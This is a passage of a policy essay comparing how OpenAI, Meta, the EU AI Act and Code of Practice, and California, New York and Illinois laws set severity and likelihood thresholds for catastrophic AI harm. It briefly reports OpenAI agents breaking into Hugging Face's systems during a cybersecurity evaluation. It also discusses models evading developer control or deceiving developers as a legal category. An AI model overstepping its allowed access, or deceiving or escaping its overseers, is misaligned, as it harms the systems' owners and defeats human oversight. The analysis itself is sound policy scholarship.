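OpenAI refers to harm that becomes inevitable once the outcome has occurred, which is closer to a runaway process. "Irremediable" can hardly mean permanent loss here, because any harm with thousands of deaths would then meet the criterion automatically. The Frontier Model Forum's reason for grouping sudden and irreversible harms together is that they typically come without adequate warning, so developers may not have time to react. A company cannot rely on fixing problems after they appear if the damage is complete within minutes or cannot be repaired.

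A pandemic takes weeks or months to spread, so it qualifies only if people have no feasible way to stop it. That is likely with a new pathogen, against which OpenAI expects society to have few safeguards. A known pathogen might not qualify. If health authorities had enough vaccine to end an outbreak after 5,000 deaths, the outbreak would exceed OpenAI's harm threshold but, read literally, fail the last criterion, because it would be slow and there would be a remedy. OpenAI still tracks help with known pathogens, either because it doubts that vaccines would arrive in time or because it doesn't apply the criterion so literally.

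A power-grid outage is instantaneous, so it meets the last criterion even if engineers restore the power within a week, but it may not be severe enough. If an outage cost $5 billion a day, an invented figure, it would take 40 days to reach $200 billion, the lowest amount that fits OpenAI's threshold. It would take only four days to reach $20 billion and fit the Frontier Model Forum's description. The faster engineers can repair the grid, the less likely the outage is to cause enough damage to count as severe. An outage in a very cold winter could reach the threshold sooner by causing deaths.

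A campaign of political manipulation usually works slowly, and people can answer it with journalism, counter-arguments or another election, so the criterion excludes it. The exception would be a campaign that brings to power a government that abolishes fair elections, which could leave voters without a remedy. But OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so the loss of a democracy would not count by itself. To show that such a campaign meets all five criteria, someone would have to trace a path from it to something like a war or an economic collapse, and explain why AI made the outcome newly possible even though propaganda is much older than AI.

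Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and says it handles them through other safety processes. Yet one of the three cybersecurity outcomes it lists is mass casualties or significant financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams at scale, including schemes in which criminals groom their victims. Those losses build up victim by victim, and a bank can repay stolen money. Fraud seems to meet the test only if Meta considers each theft separately, since the victim feels it at once, rather than a year of thefts together. A company could divide many other slow harms in the same way, so the test depends heavily on what the company treats as a single outcome.

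### Where severity did not decide

In the 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked categories to the research categories. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI prioritizes research on nuclear risks because it considers them likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. But it places both below cybersecurity, whereas a ranking by worst-case harm would put nuclear weapons at or near the top.

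OpenAI explains that basic information about weapon design is public, but building a working weapon requires extensive, classified expertise. It also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. The need for fissile material makes the harm less likely. Because the expertise is classified, OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

A good practical argument for this decision is that a threshold nobody at the company can test would never trigger any duties. OpenAI also still builds safeguards to stop its models from assisting with weapons, and it would strengthen them in consultation with the US government if it found that a model could meaningfully help someone obtain a nuclear weapon undetected. But a danger that a company cannot measure may still be large. Government scientists with the right clearance could test what OpenAI cannot, so the obstacle is partly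 who does the testing.

In the same revision, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category, even though it had no estimate of the casualties. It worries that AI could speed up AI research until new risks appear faster than the company can identify and control them, and it describes the possible consequences as severe but hard to predict. Meta likewise defines its loss-of-control outcomes by failures of oversight instead of numbers of deaths. OpenAI can at least measure how much a model speeds up research, so it tracks self-improvement although nobody can estimate how bad the worst harm would be. It does not track nuclear capabilities, which could enable a nuclear explosion.

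OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but does not specify which criteria they fail. It also says that many of them need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through rules on model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This accurately describes the categories, but a risk that fails the criteria because its harm is gradual or hard to count may still be large.

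OpenAI uses severity first as a minimum requirement, and then to set priorities within a category. For example, it concentrates on biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biological results as an indicator for both.

### The High and Critical tiers

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each tracked category. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. It reaches the Critical threshold if it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

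| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
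| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI's High and Critical tiers differ in the novelty of the threat, which often goes with severity but is not the same thing. Smallpox, a known disease, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. A model that helped a novice make a similar known virus would be High, while a model that helped an expert design a new one would be Critical, though either virus could kill millions. OpenAI mentions millions of deaths only in the Critical tier, and its concern in the High tier is that attacks with known agents would become more likely and frequent. The boundary therefore partly separates more frequent harm from more extreme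 harm.

Novelty can also be a rough sign that a harm will be hard to remedy. Hospitals have treatments for some familiar diseases, and software companies have patches for familiar flaws, but neither has had time to prepare for new ones. OpenAI similarly says that novel cyberattacks generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. This extra requirement is sensible because someone could steal the model, or the model could cause harm itself, before release.

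OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. The requirements would then be lighter even though the worst harm would be just as severe. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the general danger that the accepted level of risk can rise step by step if developers measure the risk they add against whatever is already on the market. OpenAI judges novelty against 2021 tools, which works against risk creep because later AI models do not count as existing tools.

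Meta's tiers depend on how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model is in the moderate or lower tier if it could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's threat scenarios, and in the high tier if its deployment could. It is in the critical tier if continued development could itself contribute substantially, or if deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta classes all the outcomes as catastrophic, so their relative severity does not affect the tier. For example, help with what Meta calls medium-impact weapons can trigger the same duties as help with new high-impact ones.

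Meta can place a model in its critical tier because of a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity it cannot adequately describe or limit with current methods, so uncertainty about a risk can count against deployment. But the same uncertainty could keep a risk out of the framework, because Meta includes only outcomes for which it can define a scenario to simulate.

### OpenAI's use of the Critical tier for Astra

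OpenAI's rule for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard when it wrote the rule in April 2025. Its published security controls were for High models, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)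 reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

A security incident also slowed OpenAI's work that summer. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads, but those that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the Critical rule explains only part of the slowdown.

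The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

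Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. None of its three posts describes a complete halt to Astra's development. In OpenAI's favour, the model was only possibly Critical until 1 September, and by then the company had described and applied stricter controls. The rule also requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, so the company can end a halt by writing its own standard. But OpenAI had not published the update it had expected to make before any model reached Critical. It set out the new controls in blog posts instead, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which controls amount to the Critical standard and which are temporary.

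A Critical rating did not prevent release. On the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a broadly available version was coming soon, and AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI released a second model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers.

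The Astra case also shows how OpenAI judges severity before a capability exists. In 2025 OpenAI assumed that an AI able to find and use flaws in all software could lead to catastrophe, for instance through attacks on military or industrial systems. In 2026 it tested whether Astra had the ability described in the threshold. The threshold succeeded in that its description was clear enough to use some 16 months after OpenAI published it. But the tests provided no evidence about how many people an attack could kill or what it could cost, which also depends on whether defenders fix flaws before attackers use them. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes.

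### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the company as rewriting it. As of early December 2026, no published successor to the April 2025 version is known, and OpenAI was still using the Critical label in November.

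OpenAI has since changed its practices. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would take the form of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that it had introduced safety cases and was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

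OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words or word fragments. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

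Low perplexity is a sign of general ability, but it does not show whether a model can help with a particular harm, such as making a virus or breaking into a power station. Thresholds based on perplexity could help with unforeseen dangers, because they could apply before anyone had described the worst case, but they could not rank one danger above another. They would also be hard to enforce. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. It adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

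### Judgement without stated probabilities

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised the lack of explicit estimates of severity and probability. The framework that it scored zero for quantified risk tolerance has a top tier that refers to millions of deaths, as OpenAI's Critical tier does. OpenAI states a size of harm but not what probability of that harm it would accept. A quantified limit might be that releasing a model can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 2,000 people. That would allow up to 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 additional expected deaths a year, and critics could argue about whether that was too many.

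The companies say in their defence that they have no sound basis for such a number. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often use the historical failure rates of components, whereas numerical estimates for AI often come from experts' judgement. AI developers also have to consider deliberate misuse more than aircraft makers do, and attackers can change tactics after a failed attempt. A precise figure based on weak evidence could give false confidence.

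This is a fair objection to precise figures, but a company that makes a qualitative judgement, such as declaring a risk "sufficiently minimised", has still accepted some remaining probability, even if nobody wrote it down. It could publish a wide range, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and explain what would change the estimate.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). The real chance could be much lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect abuse and applies tighter limits to high-risk accounts. It could also be higher for an attacker who learns from each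 refusal. The refusal rate is evidence that one safeguard has improved, but estimating the probability of thousands of deaths would also require knowing how the other safeguards perform and how many attackers there are.

When a company gives no number, more depends on who makes the judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides and can accept any remaining risk, although the board can reverse the decision. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can read OpenAI's criteria and many of its test results, but they cannot tell whether its leaders accepted a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of severe harm when they released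 Astra.

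## Laws that set a level of harm in the European Union and the United States

OpenAI and Meta chose their own harm thresholds and can change them. Legislators have also had to decide how bad a harm must be before AI developers owe duties to the public. The European Union's rules describe this level without a figure and consider how hard a harm is to reverse. California, New York and Illinois all set the level at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and their definitions don't include reversibility.

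### Risk in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act (2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. Under this definition, a regulator could multiply the two to get expected harm, or could draw a grid with five levels of each and treat everything in the most severe row as unacceptable, which is close to ranking by severity.

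The Act has a separate term, systemic risk, for dangers from the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A systemic risk must be specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "Reasonably foreseeable" means the harm must be plausible, but the definition sets no minimum probability.

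A model can come under the systemic-risk rules before anyone has assessed the harm it could do. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model using criteria such as its size, test results and number of users. The training threshold lets developers know early that the duties apply, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

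### Article 7 and outcomes that are hard to reverse

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex that works somewhat like a treaty schedule. The Commission can add to it without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under Article 7, a new entry must fall within an area already in the annex, such as employment, education or law enforcement. It must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of uses already listed.

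Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for this comparison but does not assign them weights. Several concern the severity of the harm, including its intensity and how many people it could affect, while others concern its likelihood, including past harm and documented concerns about future harm. The Commission must also consider how far people depend on the system's output, whether a person can override it, and the size and likelihood of the system's benefits. A very useful system may therefore stay off the list, much as industrial demand keeps some poisons in the lower schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

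One criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome with the technical means available. Under the Act, an outcome that adversely affects health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. For example, if hiring software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, the employer could reopen her application the next morning, but the Commission cannot treat the rejection as easily reversible because it affected a fundamental right.

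This stops companies from dismissing a wrongful decision on the grounds that somebody could have undone it. But it also makes the criterion of little use. A use can join the list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and harm to any of these is by definition not easily reversible. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish a wrongful rejection from a wrongful death. It might still help with a system whose errors are mostly trivial and only occasionally affect someone's rights.

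Irreversibility also appears in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Read literally, this phrase would exclude almost every power cut, because engineers eventually restore the supply. A power cut that killed someone or seriously damaged property would still qualify under other parts of the definition.

### Speed, reversal and tiers in the Code of Practice

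The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how a developer can meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by listing the risks that could come from the model and examining the characteristics of each. The essential characteristics come from the Act's definition, and the Code adds six contributing ones, including speed and difficulty of reversal. A risk is fast if the harm could happen rapidly, possibly before anyone can respond. It is difficult to reverse if it would cause lasting changes that take extraordinary effort or resources to repair, or that nobody can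 repair. The other four are whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities, whether it grows with the model's reach, whether it could set off further risks, and whether a few people or events could cause disproportionate harm.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a harm only if it is sudden or has no remedy. Under the Code, speed and difficulty of reversal count towards classing a risk as systemic, but neither is necessary, so a slow, repairable harm can still qualify. The Code's test for difficulty of reversal is also easier to meet than OpenAI's. For example, the caesium contamination in Goiânia was repairable, but the clean-up could well count as extraordinary effort under the Code. The Code's weakness is that it gives these factors no weights, so two developers could study the same slow harm and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is systemic.

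After identifying a risk, a signatory estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", so a company without good data can still comply. The Code's preamble refers to the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. A company therefore cannot leave out a risk just because nobody knows its probability. The preamble does not specify how large a possible harm must be to justify an expensive safeguard.

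The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, based on what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Each signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

The unreached tier requires a company to describe a dangerous capability before it builds a model that has it. If a model reaches the top tier, the company must define a new tier above it. Defining tiers in advance is useful because a company that waits until testing to define the next danger will be under commercial pressure to define it as something its model can't quite do. But the Code does not require companies to estimate how many people a model in the unreached tier could kill. A company could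 comply by describing a capability clearly even if it poorly understands the harm that capability would enable.

### The figures in American law

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill would have required developers of powerful models to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million. The bill set no number for "mass casualties." Its final version also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, so a court could have applied it to a disaster the bill did not describe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to propose a different policy.

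SB 53, signed in September 2025, followed from that group's report. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a harm above either figure. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
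- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The size of the harm is therefore not enough. For example, a bridge collapse that killed 200 people because engineers relied on a model's faulty calculations would not qualify, since the model would have done none of these things.

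New York's law originally set a higher casualty threshold. It applied to harm that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then replaced that text with the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which closely follows California's law. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported in March that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the change. In July, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes as modelled after similar bills in the other two states.

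The UK's National Risk Register, which the government uses to plan for emergencies, offers a comparison from outside AI.

| Source of the figure | People harmed | Money | Wording on likelihood | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as passed | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | "Foreseeable and material" | In force since January 2026 |
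| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | "Foreseeable and material" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | "Foreseeable and material" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| UK National Risk Register, catastrophic level | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | Scored separately | Guides emergency planning |

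American legislators use "catastrophic" for much smaller events than British planners do. On the British register's five-level scale, 51 deaths would fall in the middle level, which the British government calls moderate. The American threshold can be met with even fewer deaths because it also counts serious injuries. The ratio of money to people is roughly the same in both sources. The state laws equate $1 billion with 50 people, or $20 million each, which is close to the register's £20 million per death.

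These figures set the threshold for catastrophic risk but don't rank harms above it. An attack that could kill 60 people and one that could kill 60 million are both catastrophic risks, and the statutes attach the same duties to both. California's legislators wrote in their opening findings that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the operative sections let companies decide what that means. A developer's published framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and these "may include" several tiers. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires tiers for the four named risks.

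### How likelihood comes back in

The wording on likelihood changed more than the figures did. Under an early version of SB 1047, a developer could declare a model safe only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the version that passed, a developer could not release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. SB 53 later used the phrase "foreseeable and material". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that New York's original bill had a narrower liability standard, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

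Suppose that a model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 60 people. The early version of SB 1047 would probably have covered this case, because the developer could not rule out such an attack. Under the version that passed, coverage would have depended on whether running that risk was reasonable, and so perhaps on the cost of avoiding it. A one in 100,000 chance is not a "probable consequence". Under the current laws, the attack may well be foreseeable, but it is unclear whether a chance that small is material.

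The word "foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody can describe a path to, and "material" excludes risks too slight to matter. Neither term has a numerical threshold, so legislators fixed the size of the harm precisely but left its probability to the judgement of the developer and perhaps later a court. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the phrase in these laws.

Courts might consider the size of a harm when deciding whether a risk is material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court applied the same reasoning to AI, a one in 100,000 chance of ten million deaths (100 expected deaths a year) could be material even if the same chance of 60 deaths (0.0006 expected deaths a year) was not. Severity would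 then matter well above the threshold of 50 people, but as part of something like an expected-harm test. But investor law has a different purpose, and a court would not have to follow it.

All three laws exempt risks from information that people can already find in a substantially similar form. The exemption doesn't apply if the source is another foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model these laws regulate, so a developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. Like OpenAI's comparison with 2021 tools, excluding other models as sources limits risk creep.

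### Irreversibility in the state laws

Under the state laws, whether a harm is reversible does not affect whether it counts as catastrophic. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of equipment would be above the threshold even if insurers replaced the equipment within a year, while an attack that destroyed $900 million of irreplaceable archives would be below it. Many of the worst harms are irreversible because they involve deaths, but only in the sense that the loss is permanent.

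The omission matters more for harms that are hard to stop once the means to cause them have spread. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied a dangerous model, the developer would have no duty under that provision to report it until someone was hurt, and by then nobody could recall the copies. Loss of control over a model is also reportable only if it causes death or injury, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

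The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to California's bill to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Companies are spared from reporting incidents of these kinds that cause no harm, but for stolen weights the deadline now falls after the time when a warning would be most useful. Under the EU's Code, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been injured.

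To prevent theft, the laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased model weights, and the developer can face a penalty for not following that framework. This duty is stricter for more dangerous models only if the developer writes the framework that way.

### OpenAI under both sets of rules

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's law and the EU's Code. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework, which has a higher harm threshold. The lowest figures that fit that threshold are 2,000 people and $200 billion, which are 40 and 200 times the legal thresholds.

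Despite this large change, the capability tiers are almost the same. The new document's Tier 3 for cybersecurity is nearly word for word the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats likewise matches the High threshold, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. OpenAI apparently did not derive the tiers from a number of deaths. If it had, a model able to help kill 51 people would probably sit in a lower tier than one able to help kill thousands.

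OpenAI's wording also differs from the law in how it treats injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the statutory threshold but not a threshold of 50 deaths. OpenAI may still assess such an attack, because it introduces its figures with "including". A company can narrow a legal test in this way, even unintentionally, when it turns the test into an internal rule.

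The law's clearest effect is on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the same models, includes influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The European Code requires this because harmful manipulation is one of its four named risks. California's law does not, since manipulating voters is not one of the three model behaviours in its definition of catastrophic risk.

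OpenAI publishes three tiers each for cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release works better for influence operations than testing beforehand. That is plausible, because the harm depends on how many fake accounts someone runs and how many people believe them, which a laboratory test can't easily measure. But the Code seems to require tiers for manipulation, because it allows a company to use other criteria only for risks outside these four. OpenAI's document is a public summary of its European framework, so the full version may contain them.

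OpenAI has already rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3, the top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If Astra is also in Tier 3, the Code's rule on unreached tiers would require OpenAI to add a Tier 4. That tier would have to describe a cyber capability beyond autonomous attacks on many of the world's best-defended systems. OpenAI could define it by scale or speed instead of skill, for example by how many critical systems a model could disable in a day before defenders could respond.

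### The objections to fixed numbers

A threshold of 50 people is arbitrary in that nobody can explain why it is not 40 or 60. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Halving the figure widened the law while most other amendments were narrowing it. The IAEA also relied on judgement for some of its cut-offs, but it could check them against past accidents, whereas California had no AI catastrophe to check against.

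A forecast of deaths from an AI-assisted attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so moving the threshold from 50 to 100 would change few assessments of future risk. An exact threshold is more useful after an incident, when officials can count the dead and injured. A state could set a precise number for reporting and several broad bands, perhaps a factor of ten apart, for judging capabilities in advance, but none of the three laws has such bands.

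Inflation also reduces the value of fixed sums of money, so the law would gradually cover smaller harms. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 24 years would buy what about $490 million buys today. The required yearly review by California's Department of Technology covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. New York and Illinois ask their agencies to recommend any changes to their laws, which could include changes to the harm figures.

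The single-incident rule has larger effects. If 100 unconnected people each use the same model to make a poison and each kill three victims, the model has contributed to 300 deaths, but no single incident has killed more than 50 people. If an autonomous model steals $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year, the losses total $2 billion, and whether they count depends on whether a court treats the thefts as one incident or 100,000.

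California's legislators considered wording that would have covered more of these cases. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a draft of SB 53 that referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year of thefts by one model would probably count as a scheme, but the 100 unconnected poisonings probably would not, because the killers used the same tool without planning together.

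The narrower rule is defensible because almost any widely used product eventually contributes to 50 serious injuries, and a law that added them up without limit would treat cars and kitchen knives as catastrophic. A single event is also easier to investigate and to trace to a model. But the rule gives more weight to sudden harms than to those that build up, much as OpenAI's requirement of sudden or irremediable harm does. For a model that lowers the skill needed for small attacks, total harm may be the better measure of severity.

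Some harms can't sensibly be measured in deaths or dollars. A model could help a government identify and silence its critics without killing 50 people or damaging any property, and the state laws set no threshold for that harm. The laws also cover only some economic harm, because they count "damage to, or loss of, property" and exclude falls in the value of shares. A cyberattack that closed ports for a week could cost businesses billions in delayed trade, but lawyers might dispute whether delay is a loss of property. California's earlier draft, which referred to damage to "rights in money or property", would have left less room for dispute.

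The EU avoids this problem by including effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, but as a result nobody can say exactly when an effect on society becomes significant. Two people who agree on every fact about an influence campaign could still disagree on whether it is a systemic risk, and they could not settle the disagreement by counting.

### The case for a number

Legal certainty is the best argument for fixed figures. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to guess whether "mass casualties" meant ten people or a thousand. With a stated number, the developer knows which harms its framework must address, and a regulator can point to the figure if it thinks the developer has ignored one of those harms. This matters when there are penalties, which under New York's law and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* can reach $1 million for a first violation and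 $3 million for later ones.

A clear test of harm is even more useful when deadlines are short. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can find out within 72 hours roughly how many people an attack has injured, but it could spend weeks debating whether the effects on society were significant.

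Using the same number in several states also makes compliance easier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those in California and New York, so a company can assess its model once for all three. A number is also easier to copy than a judgement, because legislators in a fourth state could adopt it without deciding what makes AI dangerous.

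The harm figures are only part of what makes the laws predictable. A developer that knows the threshold is 50 people must still decide whether a risk of crossing it is "foreseeable and material". The laws are clearest about whom they cover. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can check both figures before it releases anything, without estimating how many people the model could kill.

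## Particle colliders and harm of tiny or unknown probability

American legislators defined how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how unlikely it must be before the risk can be ignored. Physicists faced that question in 1999, when people feared that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. The physicists calculated that the chance was extremely small. Critics then asked whether it was small enough, given that the disaster would kill everyone, and whether anyone should trust a calculated probability that low.

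### The cosmic-ray argument

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started, a letter in *Scientific American* raised the fear that it could create a black hole. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, though he called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about it soon spread through the press.

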